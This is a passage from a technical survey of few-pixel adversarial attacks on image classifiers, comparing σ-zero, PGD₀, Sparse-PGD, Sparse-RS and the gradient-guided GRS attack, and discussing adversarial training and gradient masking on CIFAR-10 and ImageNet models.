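Only an image that survives both runs of Sparse-PGD can cost more than 6 units. For the model trained against l∞ attacks in the earlier results table, which classified 87.4% of images correctly, the unprojected run left 15.6% unbroken and the projected run would have left at most 9.0%. Even if every run used all its steps, the average cost per correctly classified image would be at most

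3 + 3 × 15.6/87.4 + 1 × 9.0/87.4 = 3.6 units.

The true average is lower, because each run stops once it succeeds. The average comes close to 7 units on models that resist Sparse-PGD, where most images go through all three attacks. On one such model, Zhong and Liu needed 148 minutes for 1,000 images, compared with 42 to 45 minutes for a single version of Sparse-PGD.

### σ-zero and PGD₀ under a pixel budget

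In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared these attacks at the same pixel budgets. σ-zero ran for 10,000 steps, and PGD₀ had 100 restarts of 100 steps each. With a budget of 20 pixels, the robust accuracy of nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, was 15–30% under PGD₀, somewhat lower than the 19–37% under σ-zero. The table shows results for some of these models and four ImageNet models. For Sparse-PGD, it shows the result of the better of the two versions.

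| Model | Pixels | σ-zero | PGD₀ | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞-robust ResNet-18 | 20 | 23.4% | 21.4% | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-10, l2-robust ResNet-18 | 20 | 26.9% | 15.1% | 5.8% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-10, l2-robust WideResNet | 20 | 37.1% | 29.5% | 10.7% | 13.5% |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 50 | 5.7% | 48.2% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50, model A | 50 | 8.1% | 36.6% | 10.5% | 9.5% |
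| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50, model B | 50 | 6.9% | 29.7% | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT | 50 | 37.2% | 55.1% | 30.5% | 40.3% |

Croce and Hein designed PGD₀ for fixed budgets, so the use of a fixed budget does not explain its poor results. Its step size may explain why it did so badly on ImageNet. The total step was 120,000/255, or about 471, for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This averages 0.15 per value on a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.003 on the larger ImageNet image. Shorter steps make it even harder for a new pixel to replace one already in the set. A test with longer steps on ImageNet would show how much of the gap is due to step size.

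The CIFAR-10 results count less against σ-zero, because Cinà and colleagues built it to minimize the number of changes. It ran without a budget, but the test counted an image as broken only if the result differed in at most k pixels. σ-zero also minimizes changed channel values rather than changed pixels, so it ranks 30 changed values in 30 pixels above 45 changed values in 15 pixels, even though only the second result fits a budget of 20 pixels. A version that counted pixels and stopped at the budget would probably do better.

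Even with these disadvantages, σ-zero beat both Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS on the two robust ResNet-50 models for ImageNet, and its results were not significantly different from those of GRS, the strongest single attack in the test. It also reduced model B's robust accuracy to 6.9%, compared with 7.6% for the full sparse-AutoAttack ensemble, though a gap of seven images in 1,000 could be due to chance. σ-zero is therefore worth running on large images even when the budget is fixed, but its failure on a CIFAR-10 image is weak evidence that 20 pixels are too few.

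## How far the gradient can be trusted when choosing pixels (GRS)

Sparse-PGD follows the gradient at every step, even when the attack gets worse, while Sparse-RS never computes it. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measures which parts of the gradient are reliable enough to use, then introduces an attack that uses them, called Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS).

### A proposal and an acceptance rule

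The researchers describe every attack with a pixel budget as a local search that keeps a current support and a value for each pixel in it. A proposal step generates a new support or new values, and an acceptance rule determines whether the search adopts them.

| Attack | Proposal | Accepts the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA | the pair of pixels with the highest saliency | always |
| LocSearchAdv | the five pixels with the strongest probes | always |
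| GreedyPixel | the best corner for the next pixel on a fixed list | if the margin falls |
| Sparse-PGD | a gradient step on pixel scores and values | always |
| Sparse-RS | a random swap with random corner colours | if the loss falls |
| GRS | a random swap that favours pixels with good gradient scores | if the margin falls |

CornerSearch fits this description only loosely, because it draws each candidate from scratch instead of changing a current one.

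The acceptance rule matters most when the gradient contains no useful information. Suppose that 50 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image are helpful, and that an attack with a budget of 20 succeeds once its support contains ten of them. If an attack chooses pixels blindly and accepts every step, all ten have to be in the support at the same moment. The chance of this at any one step is at most

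(20 choose 10) × (50/1,024)¹⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸,

so success takes about 7 × 10⁷ steps.

An attack that swaps pixels just as blindly but keeps only the swaps that improve the result can collect the helpful pixels one at a time. The calculation used for Sparse-RS's random swaps gives about 20 steps for the first helpful pixel, about 45 for the tenth, and about 300 for all ten.

The example assumes that each helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount and that pixels don't interact. It also describes the worst case for an attack that accepts every change, since Sparse-PGD usually gets some guidance from the gradient.

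### Why a full pixel change breaks the prediction

A first-order prediction multiplies the slope at the current image by the size of the change. Let gᵢ be the slopes of the margin for the colour channels of pixel i, and v the change to those channels. The predicted change in the margin is ⟨gᵢ, v⟩, the sum over the channels of slope times change. The true change Δm satisfies

|Δm − ⟨gᵢ, v⟩| ≤ λᵢC/2,

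where C is the number of channels and λᵢ limits how quickly the slopes can change as the pixel changes. In words, the prediction can be wrong by up to half the curvature times the number of channels.

The bound comes from following the pixel from its old value to its new one. When the pixel has moved a fraction t of the way, the slopes have changed by at most λᵢ · t · ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the Euclidean length of the full change. The resulting errors add up to at most λᵢ‖v‖²/2. No channel can change by more than 1, so ‖v‖² is at most C.

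The error in the gradient's prediction grows with the square of the change to the pixel, while the predicted gain grows only in proportion to the change. For example, if brightening a grey pixel by v changes the margin by −v + 1.5v², the gradient predicts a drop of v and the error is 1.5v².

| Brightening v | Predicted change in margin | True change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.029 |
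| 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.085 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| 1 | −1 | +0.5 |

An l∞ attack that shifts each value by 8/255 stays near the top of this table. A sparse attack that turns a black pixel white is in the last row, where following the gradient makes the attack worse. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another discrete problem, where prediction errors rise strongly with the size of the change.

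Let Φᵢ be the predicted fall in the margin if pixel i takes its best corner value. The bound guarantees that adding the pixel lowers the margin if Φᵢ is larger than the error limit, λᵢC/2. An attacker can be sure that one pixel is better than another only if its Φ is larger by more than the sum of their error limits.

Even if the gradient exactly predicts the effect of changing each pixel alone, it may not identify the best set of pixels to change together. The four-pixel classifier's margin, m = 3 − 2a − b − c − 2bc, is linear in each pixel separately, so every λᵢ is zero and the gradient predicts each single change exactly. JSMA still picks the wrong pair because b and c interact.

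### What the researchers measured

The researchers compared predictions with true effects directly on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet models, without estimating λᵢ for real networks. For each model they ran a trial search and stopped it before steps 100 and 1,000. At each stop they took 64 images that the search had not yet broken, added every unused pixel separately at the corner indicated by the gradient, and recorded the true margin. They also restored every changed pixel separately. They used none of these images in the final evaluation.

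The table shows the results before step 1,000, leaving out two CIFAR-10 models trained specifically against sparse attacks. The first three rows are correlations, where 1 means that predictions and true effects agree perfectly (in the second and third rows, that they give the same order) and 0 means no relation.

| Measurement | CIFAR-10, nine robust models | CIFAR-10, standard | ImageNet, four robust models | ImageNet, standard |
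|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gain from adding a pixel | 0.10 to 0.28 | −0.09 | −0.05 to 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Order of the pixels to add | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.06 to 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Order of the pixels to restore | 0.07 to 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.63 to 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Gradient picks the best of eight corners | 26–36% | 23% | 15–23% | 21% |

On every model, the predicted gain from adding a pixel is a poor guide to its actual effect. On the standard ImageNet model, the relation is slightly negative, so pixels with larger predicted gains tended to do worse.

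Adding a pixel from the very top of the gradient's ranking can weaken the attack. The next table shows the average effect of adding a pixel from the top 0.1% of the ranking, which is about 50 pixels on an ImageNet photograph and one on a CIFAR-10 image.

| Model | Predicted change in margin | True change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-18 | −0.074 | +0.020 |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50, model B | −0.079 | +0.053 |
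| CIFAR-10, l∞-robust PreActResNet-18 | −0.461 | −0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, l2-robust ResNet-18 | −0.564 | −0.110 |

On the two CIFAR-10 models, the top pixels help, but by only a fifth or a sixth of the predicted amount. On the two ImageNet models, adding a top pixel raises the margin on average. The researchers conclude that the pixels with the largest gradients are also the most non-linear. Some of these pixels may still help, but an attacker has to test them to find out which ones do.

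The gradient is much better at ranking pixels to restore than pixels to add, at least on ImageNet. Restoring a pixel is as large a change as adding it, so the Taylor bound alone doesn't explain the difference. On CIFAR-10, the reliability of this ranking varies between models and closely follows which of two older attacks, Sparse-PGD or Sparse-RS, works better. The correlation was at least 0.36 on the five models where Sparse-PGD won and at most 0.25 on the seven where Sparse-RS won.

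### Why the sign is more useful than the ranking

An attacker needs only the sign of the slope in each channel to choose a pixel's colour. If the margin falls as red increases, the attacker sets red to its maximum, and otherwise to its minimum. But choosing which pixel to change means comparing the predicted gains of more than a thousand pixels on CIFAR-10 and more than 50,000 on ImageNet, and each prediction has its own error.

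The researchers also prove how much the signs help. Compared with a random corner, the corner that follows the signs lowers the margin on average by at least

‖gᵢ‖₁/2 − λᵢC,

where ‖gᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. A random corner picks the better end of each channel half the time, so the signs save half of each slope, minus a possible error from the curvature. With slopes of −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the first term is 0.3, and the signs are certain to help on average if λᵢ is below 0.1.

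The signs pointed to the best corner more often than the 12.5% expected by chance, but in less than half of cases. At randomly chosen positions on the nine robust CIFAR-10 models, the corner given by the signs was 1.3 to 3.0 times as likely as a random corner to produce an improvement. On ImageNet the ratio was only 1.06 to 1.22.

Research on adversarial training also suggests that pixel positions are harder to choose than pixel values. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) attributes the failure of training with one-step sparse attacks mainly to poorly chosen positions rather than the size of the changes.

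### Five rules for using the gradient

The researchers turned these findings into five rules:

1. Accept a proposal only if the model's true margin falls, whatever the gradient predicts.
2. Choose new pixels at random, with a mild preference for those that the gradient ranks highly.
3. Choose the pixels to restore with a stronger preference for those that the gradient ranks as least useful.
4. Set each new pixel to the corner given by the signs of its gradient, and spend no further steps on adjusting values.
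5. After proposing a pixel, don't propose it again until the search has accepted a change.

A temperature T controls the strength of the preference in the second and third rules. GRS standardizes the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then draws each pixel with a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its standardized score. At T = 1, a pixel with z = 4 is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to be drawn as an average pixel, but at T = 4 it is only e, or about 2.7, times as likely. A very high temperature makes all pixels equally likely, as in Sparse-RS, and a temperature close to zero makes GRS always pick the top one. GRS uses T = 4 for new pixels and T = 1 for pixels to restore.

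A high temperature limits the harm that a misleading ranking can do. Let μ be the average standardized score of the changes that would really improve the attack. If the scores follow a normal distribution, weighted draws find an improvement at least

exp(μ/T − 1/(2T²))

times as often as uniform draws. Suppose the ranking is misleading and μ is −0.5. The attack then keeps at least 86% of the uniform success rate at T = 4, but the guarantee drops to 37% at T = 1. If μ is +0.5, the guaranteed factor is 1.10 at T = 4 and exactly 1 at T = 1, so a stronger preference isn't necessarily better even when the ranking is informative.

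Real scores can be far from normally distributed. On the three robust convolutional networks for ImageNet, a few pixels have extremely high scores. At T = 4, the top 1% of pixels receive 18–24% of the draws, and at T = 2, the attack effectively chooses among one to three pixels out of 50,126. The gradient stays the same until the search accepts a change, so without the fifth rule the attack would keep proposing the same few pixels.

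GRS enforces the fifth rule with a tabu list of every pixel it has proposed to add or restore since the last accepted change. It can't propose these pixels again until it clears the list, which it does when it accepts a change or when too few unlisted pixels remain for the next swap. With k = 50 and one swap at a time, it clears the list after at most 50 rejections, because by then the list contains the whole support. The list comes from tabu search, a 1980s optimization method that, unlike GRS, accepts a worse solution when it can't find a better one.

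### One step of GRS

GRS starts like Sparse-RS, with k random pixels, and then repeats these steps:

1. Use the gradient at the current image to compute Φᵢ for every pixel outside the support, and the predicted contribution of every pixel inside it.
2. Decide how many pixels to swap. The number starts at 80% of k and falls in stages, usually to one or two.
3. Draw the new pixels at T = 4 and the pixels to restore at T = 1, skipping any on the tabu list. Add all of them to the list.
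4. Set the new pixels to the corners given by the gradient's signs and restore the others.
5. Run the model on the result. If the margin has fallen, keep the new image and its gradient and empty the tabu list. Otherwise go back to the previous image.

The attack stops as soon as the margin is negative. When the margin is 0.5 or more, far from the decision boundary, it uses the cross-entropy's gradient instead of the margin's gradient, but it always uses the margin to decide whether to accept a change.

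The four-pixel classifier shows how the tabu list can make up for a misleading gradient. Suppose k = 2, the support is a and b, and the margin is 0. GRS has to replace a with c.

| Pixel | Predicted contribution or gain | Chance that GRS picks it |
|---|---|---|
| a, in the support | 2 | 12% to restore |
| b, in the support | 1 | 88% to restore |
| c, outside | 3 | 62% to add |
| d, outside | 0 | 38% to add |

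The gradient correctly favours c, but it also favours restoring b, which is wrong. The chance of drawing the right swap is only 12% × 62%, or about 7%, compared with 25% for a uniform draw. Suppose GRS first proposes replacing b with d. The margin rises to 1, so GRS rejects the swap and puts b and d on the tabu list. The only swap left is replacing a with c, which succeeds. With the list, GRS needs 4.7 steps on average. Without it, GRS would need 13.5 steps with the same preferences, and uniform swaps would need 4.

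Each GRS step takes one forward and one backward pass, like a step of Sparse-PGD. GRS uses the gradient of a new image only if it accepts that image, so skipping the backward pass after a rejection could greatly reduce its computation. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 models, with both temperatures at 4, the researchers estimated that only about 2% of single swaps before step 1,000 would lower the margin.

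An earlier method in statistics also used the gradient to propose changes and the true function to check them. Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Oops I Took A Gradient* to sample from distributions over discrete variables. Their method uses one gradient to estimate the effect of flipping each variable, draws a variable to flip, and then uses the true function to decide whether to keep the flip. They proved a limit on how much efficiency the method loses by using estimates, and this limit, too, depends on how quickly the gradient changes. Unlike GRS, which only has to find one image with a negative margin, their sampler has to visit all states in the right proportions, so it must sometimes accept a less probable one.

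### Results against sparse-AutoAttack

The main comparison tested GRS against sparse-AutoAttack, which combines Sparse-RS with both versions of Sparse-PGD. Of the 18 settings, 13 covered 12 CIFAR-10 models, and the other five each used a different ImageNet model with a budget of 50 pixels. Every attack ran for 10,000 steps on 1,000 or 2,000 images.

GRS was stronger than this combination or within one percentage point of it in 17 of the 18 settings. It also matched or beat the best single attack of the three in 17 settings. The table shows ten settings, with robust accuracy in the middle columns.

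| Model | k | Best of the three | sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | Images broken only by GRS / only by sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5 | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 14 / 20 |
| CIFAR-10, l∞-robust ResNet-18 | 20 | 9.2% | 7.6% | 5.0% | 67 / 16 |
| CIFAR-10, l∞-robust WideResNet | 20 | 5.8% | 5.2% | 3.1% | 26 / 5 |
| CIFAR-10, l∞-robust XCiT | 20 | 9.7% | 8.9% | 8.5% | 15 / 11 |
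| CIFAR-10, l2-robust ResNet-18 | 20 | 5.8% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 15 / 50 |
| CIFAR-10, l2-robust WideResNet | 20 | 10.7% | 9.0% | 7.5% | 28 / 13 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 6 / 13 |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50, model A | 50 | 9.5% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 15 / 16 |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50, model B | 50 | 9.3% | 7.6% | 6.7% | 15 / 6 |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT | 50 | 30.5% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 50 / 30 |

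The significance tests use the last column. If two attacks are equally strong, the images that only one of them breaks should split about evenly between them. GRS was significantly stronger in eight settings, seven on CIFAR-10 and the XCiT on ImageNet. It was significantly weaker in one, and the other nine differences could be due to chance. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 18 tests at the 5% level, so eight wins are solid evidence that GRS is often stronger.

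GRS's one loss was on the l2-robust ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, where even the projected version of Sparse-PGD did slightly better, at 6.3%. In an additional test on the standard ImageNet model with 100 pixels, GRS also lost significantly, leaving 0.9% of images unbroken compared with 0.3%. With 50 pixels on the same model, it lost significantly with one of three random seeds.

GRS misses some images that sparse-AutoAttack can break. On the ImageNet XCiT, combining the two attacks lowered robust accuracy to 23.4%, three points below GRS alone. A tester who has enough compute should therefore run both.

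### How much computation GRS saves

A full GRS run takes 30,000 forward passes per image. Sparse-AutoAttack takes up to 70,000, though far fewer on models that Sparse-PGD breaks easily. GRS took 138–166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 527–699 seconds for the three other attacks together. But in that comparison all three ran on every image, which doesn't happen in sparse-AutoAttack.

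The researchers also compared the attacks with nearly equal computation, using an earlier version of GRS that had no tabu list, used T = 4 on both sides and spent a quarter of its steps on adjusting values. This version was as strong as the final one on CIFAR-10. With 23,000 steps, or 6.9 units, it beat sparse-AutoAttack significantly in eight of the 13 CIFAR-10 settings. More steps alone didn't fix its weakness on the l2-robust ResNet-18, where it still lost at 5.6% against 4.7%.

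Two separate runs of 10,000 steps did better than one run of 23,000 in nine of the 13 settings, although they took fewer steps in total. This suggests that a run sometimes gets stuck at a set of pixels that it can't improve, and that a new random start helps more than extra steps.

### Which parts of GRS matter

The researchers removed parts of the attack one at a time. The table shows robust accuracy for the full attack and two weaker versions, so higher accuracy means the removed part was useful.

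| Model | k | Full GRS | No tabu list | Accepts every proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5 | 6.0% | 6.1% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10, l∞-robust ResNet-18 | 20 | 5.0% | 5.4% | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-10, l2-robust ResNet-18 | 20 | 6.4% | 6.1% | 24.4% |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 27.3% |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-18 | 50 | 4.0% | 5.1% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50, model B | 50 | 6.7% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
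| ImageNet, robust XCiT | 50 | 26.4% | 26.3% | 43.7% |

The acceptance rule had by far the largest effect. Accepting every proposal raised the share of images the attack failed to break on all ten models in this test, by 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points depending on the model.

Sparse-PGD also accepts every step, but it left only 10.0% of images unbroken on the l∞-robust ResNet-18, where GRS without its acceptance rule left 25.6%. Sparse-PGD builds up a score for each pixel over many steps, so it can keep some of its progress without rejecting anything. The ablation therefore shows that a search based on random swaps needs to reject bad ones, but not how much Sparse-PGD would gain from the same rule.

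The gradient itself had a smaller effect. In the earlier version of GRS, replacing all uses of the gradient with random choices made results worse by 1.3 to 5.9 points on five CIFAR-10 models. Using random corners instead of the gradient's signs made them worse by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and choosing the pixels uniformly by 0.5 to 1.3. Removing the steps that adjusted values made no significant difference, which supports the fourth rule.

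Both versions ran for the same number of steps in these comparisons, although a step without a gradient takes a third as much computation. The gradient's advantage might shrink if the random version used the saved computation for more queries.

The evidence for weighting new pixels by their gradient is weak on ImageNet. On the two models that the researchers used to choose the settings, the attack failed on 7.4% and 7.8% of 500 images with weighted draws and a tabu list, compared with 8.8% and 8.0% with uniform draws. The differences amount to seven images and one image. Without the tabu list, weighted draws did worse than uniform ones. The evidence for a high temperature is stronger, since lowering it to T = 1 for new pixels raised the failure rates to 13.0% and 11.0%.

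### Limits and an unexplained result

The researchers list several limits. Their bounds apply to single steps, and most modern networks are only piecewise smooth, so the slope can jump where the bound assumes gradual change. They say that the theory explains their measurements but can't predict them. They also chose three of the settings by comparing nine variants on two ImageNet models, so those settings may suit the images used in the comparison better than others. But the improvement on new images was similar, at 2.3 and 2.8 points on those two models and 0.9 to 1.6 points on the other three. GRS also needs gradients, so it can't replace a black-box attack when an attacker has only the model's outputs.

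The researchers can't explain why GRS works on two CIFAR-10 models trained against Sparse-PGD. On these models, the gradient ranks pixels slightly worse than random, following its signs gives the best corner no more often than chance, and weighted swaps succeed no more often than Sparse-RS's swaps. GRS should have no advantage, yet it matched Sparse-RS on one model and beat it by 3.4 points on the other. On that model, removing the weighted draws, the signs or the tabu list each weakened the attack.

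Differences in the code are an unlikely cause, because a version of Sparse-RS written in the GRS code did no better than the official one. However, the measurements stop before step 1,000 of a 10,000-step search and cover only single changes. The gradient may become more useful later in the search, or for swaps that work only together. Repeating the measurements near the end of a run would test whether it becomes more useful later.

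## Training models to resist few-pixel attacks

The two models on which GRS has unexplained success both had adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images labelled with the correct class. Researchers tried this defence against few-pixel attacks from the start, but with little success at first.

### Early attempts with a fixed set of attacked images

Papernot and colleagues retrained their digit network with 18,000 images that JSMA had altered. JSMA's success rate then fell by 7.2%, and the average share of pixels it changed rose by 37.5%. The same changes in their main experiment would lower the success rate from 97% to about 90% and raise the number of changed pixels from 32 to about 43. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan gained only 1–2% from training on images altered by LocSearchAdv.

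They blame the attacked images, which differ from the original data because only a few pixels are changed. That can't be the whole explanation, because later models learned a good deal from images with equally unnatural pixels.

The limits on the two attacks probably matter more. JSMA could change at most 112 pixels and had to make the network predict a chosen class, while LocSearchAdv could change 750 and succeeded with any wrong class. If retraining forces an attack to change a third more pixels, JSMA will reach its limit on some images. LocSearchAdv changed an average of only 38 pixels in its successful attacks on CIFAR-10, so it could change many more before reaching its limit. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan give no pixel counts for their retrained networks, so retraining may have forced LocSearchAdv to change more pixels without lowering its success rate.

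A fixed set of attacked images also goes out of date. Retraining changes the network's gradients, and a new attack can use weaknesses that the old images don't cover. Modern adversarial training therefore attacks the current version of the model throughout training. It looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in C(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ],

where x is a training image, y its correct class, C(x) the set of altered images that the attacker may produce, and L the loss. The attack approximates the inner maximum, and the training step then lowers the loss on the image it found. If the attack is weak, the model trains on images that are too easy. A strong attack is expensive, since 20 attack steps per update make training roughly 21 times as costly.

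### Five kinds of training compared

Croce and Hein trained models in this way with PGD₀, their projected gradient attack. The attack could change 20 pixels and ran for 40 steps per update on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. They compared these models with others trained normally, against l∞ or l2 attacks, or against σ-PGD, which makes many changes that are hard to see. The table shows robust accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images when the attacker can change 10 pixels. The "no attack" column shows accuracy on the whole test set.

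| Training | No attack | Pointwise Attack | SparseFool | PGD₀ | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.4% | 15.2% | 57.0% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Against l∞ attacks | 79.9% | 28.6% | 57.6% | 22.6% | 10.8% |
| Against l2 attacks | 80.4% | 37.6% | 60.6% | 25.4% | 13.8% |
| Against PGD₀ | 82.3% | 64.2% | 63.8% | 54.8% | 46.0% |
| Against σ-PGD | 76.2% | 41.6% | 54.4% | 6.0% | 5.6% |

The model trained against PGD₀ kept 46.0% robust accuracy under CornerSearch, more than three times that of the next best model. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell by 6 percentage points, less than with the other kinds of adversarial training. Later attacks are stronger than CornerSearch, so 46.0% is only an upper limit on its robustness.

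Resistance to one kind of change didn't carry over well to another. The model in the last row trained against attacks on up to 120 pixels, but unrestricted changes to 10 pixels fooled it on most images. In the other direction, the model trained against PGD₀ kept a robust accuracy of 34.6% when σ-PGD could make 100 changes that are hard to see, compared with 27.6% for the normal model and 50.4% for the one trained against l∞ attacks. The size of the changes in training seems to matter at least as much as their number.

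### A digit classifier that looked robust

On MNIST, the choice of attack can completely change the verdict on a model. Here the attacker can change 15 pixels.

| Training | No attack | Pointwise Attack | SparseFool | PGD₀ | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.2% | 25.6% | 41.2% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Against l∞ attacks | 98.5% | 1.6% | 96.0% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| Against l2 attacks | 99.0% | 73.0% | 85.0% | 34.0% | 55.4% |
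| Against PGD₀ | 96.4% | 55.8% | 63.6% | 74.6% | 39.8% |
| Against σ-PGD | 99.3% | 19.4% | 26.8% | 9.4% | 15.4% |

CornerSearch fooled the l∞-trained model on every image, so the model's true robust accuracy on these images is zero, and it is easier to fool than the normal model. A tester who ran only PGD₀ would measure a robust accuracy of 60.0%, and one who ran only SparseFool would conclude that l∞ training had almost solved the problem of few-pixel attacks.

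SparseFool and PGD₀ use gradients, while CornerSearch and the Pointwise Attack don't. A model trained to ignore small changes may have gradients close to zero around an image even if a large change would fool it. Suppose that brightening a black pixel to a value v gives a margin of

m = 1 − 4 · max(0, v − 0.5).

The margin stays at 1 until the pixel is half bright, so its slope at the original image is zero and a gradient attack gives the pixel the lowest rank. Turning the pixel white lowers the margin to −1, which means the model misclassifies the image. CornerSearch finds this error at once because it tests white directly. Researchers call it gradient masking when a model's gradients mislead attacks but the model can still be fooled. Croce and Hein didn't measure the gradients of their l∞ model, but its results fit this explanation.

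Testing with PGD₀ also overstates the robustness of the model trained against it. That model correctly classified 74.6% of images under PGD₀ but only 39.8% under CornerSearch, even though PGD₀ was the stronger attack on the normal and l2-trained digit models. The model had probably learned in part to resist PGD₀ in particular. When each model is tested with the attack that is strongest against it, the PGD₀-trained model classifies 39.8% of images correctly, only slightly more than the l2-trained model's 34.0%. It also makes more than four times as many errors on unaltered digits as the normal model.

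### Training against Sparse-PGD

Two newer methods, sAT (sparse adversarial training) and sTRADES, replace PGD₀ with Sparse-PGD, which chooses pixels using scores that build up over many steps. *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2024) introduced both methods.

For every batch of training images, Zhong and Liu run 20 steps of Sparse-PGD against the current model. Any wrong class counts as a successful attack. They choose between the projected and unprojected versions of the attack at random, so the model trains against more varied attacks. The published code trains for 100 passes through the data in batches of 128 images. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this is about 39,000 model updates and 780,000 attack steps.

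In sAT, the model learns from the attacked images alone. sTRADES uses a loss from TRADES, an older method for other kinds of attack:

L(x, y) + β · D(f(x), f(x′)).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image x. The second, weighted by β, measures how much the predicted probabilities f change between x and the attacked image x′. The model therefore learns to classify from the unaltered images and learns to keep its predictions stable from the attacked ones.

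*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested one sAT model and one sTRADES model, both trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 120 pixels. The sAT model still classified 80.4% of images correctly under one attack, and the sTRADES model classified 87.2% correctly under another, so their accuracy without an attack must be at least that high. Normal training of the same type of network usually reaches about 95%, so sAT lowers ordinary accuracy by at most about 15 percentage points and sTRADES by at most about 8.

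### Why one attack step isn't enough

Running fewer attack steps per update saves training time. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) examined training with a single step in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations*. They measured robust accuracy with sparse-AutoAttack, allowing it to change up to 20 pixels.

| Training method | 20 attack steps | 1 attack step |
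|---|---|---|
| sAT | 36.2% | 0.0% |
| sTRADES | 61.7% | 31.0% |

The one-step version of sAT suffers from catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to resist the weak attack used in training but remains vulnerable to stronger ones. This also happens in training against l∞ attacks, but Zhong and colleagues found that remedies developed for other distances don't work properly for sparse attacks. Training with several pixel budgets partly makes up for the poorly chosen positions of one-step attacks.

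They remedy this by smoothing the loss, so that it changes less abruptly as the attacked image changes. The results above suggest that the form of the loss matters, since sTRADES kept half of its robust accuracy with one step while sAT lost all of it. As the 20-step models show, a training method that takes less compute must still hold up against attacks other than the one it trains on.

### What other attacks found

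*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested the sAT and sTRADES models on 2,000 images with a budget of 20 pixels.

| Attack | Robust accuracy, sAT | Robust accuracy, sTRADES |
|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 78.4% | 85.8% |
| PGD₀ | 75.7% | 85.1% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 75.4% | 84.0% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| GreedyPixel | 73.5% | 83.3% |
| Sparse-RS | 35.2% | 61.4% |
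| GRS | 34.8% | 58.0% |
| sparse-AutoAttack and GRS together | 31.9% | 56.3% |

Sparse-PGD is among the strongest attacks on most other models, but on sAT and sTRADES it misses a large share of the images that can be fooled. At least 40% of all images on sAT, and at least 22% on sTRADES, resist the better version of Sparse-PGD but are fooled by GRS. Sparse-AutoAttack avoids this problem only because it includes Sparse-RS. Adding both versions of Sparse-PGD to Sparse-RS did not lower robust accuracy on sAT and lowered it by 0.1 points on sTRADES.

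Training on sparse attacks still helped considerably. Under GRS with the same budget, the nine robust CIFAR-10 models trained without them kept only 3.1–11.8% accuracy. Even the sAT model is about three times as robust as the best of those nine.

The figures for GRS are upper limits too. An earlier version of GRS that ran for 23,000 steps instead of 10,000 lowered them to 32.1% and 55.3%. The attacker also does much better when allowed to change more pixels. The next table shows the sAT model's robust accuracy at four other budgets on 1,000 images, again with the earlier version of GRS.

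| Pixels | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | GRS, earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.1% | 73.0% | 71.2% |
| 10 | 78.1% | 59.2% | 57.3% |
| 15 | 77.2% | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| 30 | 72.0% | 19.5% | 19.7% |

Allowing the attacks to change six times as many pixels lowered the figure by only 8 points for Sparse-PGD but by more than 53 for Sparse-RS. Even a tester who had run only Sparse-PGD could have noticed that something was wrong, because an attack that works properly should gain much more from the extra pixels.

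### Is this gradient masking?

The sAT and sTRADES models show gradient masking by the usual definition, since their gradients point attacks to the wrong pixels even though random swaps can fool the models. The gradient's ranking of new pixels correlates negatively with their true effects, at −0.24 on sAT and −0.17 on sTRADES. Its ranking of pixels to restore is no better. On the sAT model, restoring a random pixel raised the margin by 0.32 on average, while strongly favouring the pixels that the gradient ranked as least useful raised it by 0.44, a worse result for the attack than random choice.

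Training can easily hide a model's weaknesses without removing them. The training loss falls if the model removes a weakness, but also if its gradients change so that 20 steps of Sparse-PGD no longer find the weakness. Nothing in the procedure favours removing weaknesses over hiding them. The results suggest that both happened, with more hidden weaknesses in the sAT model.

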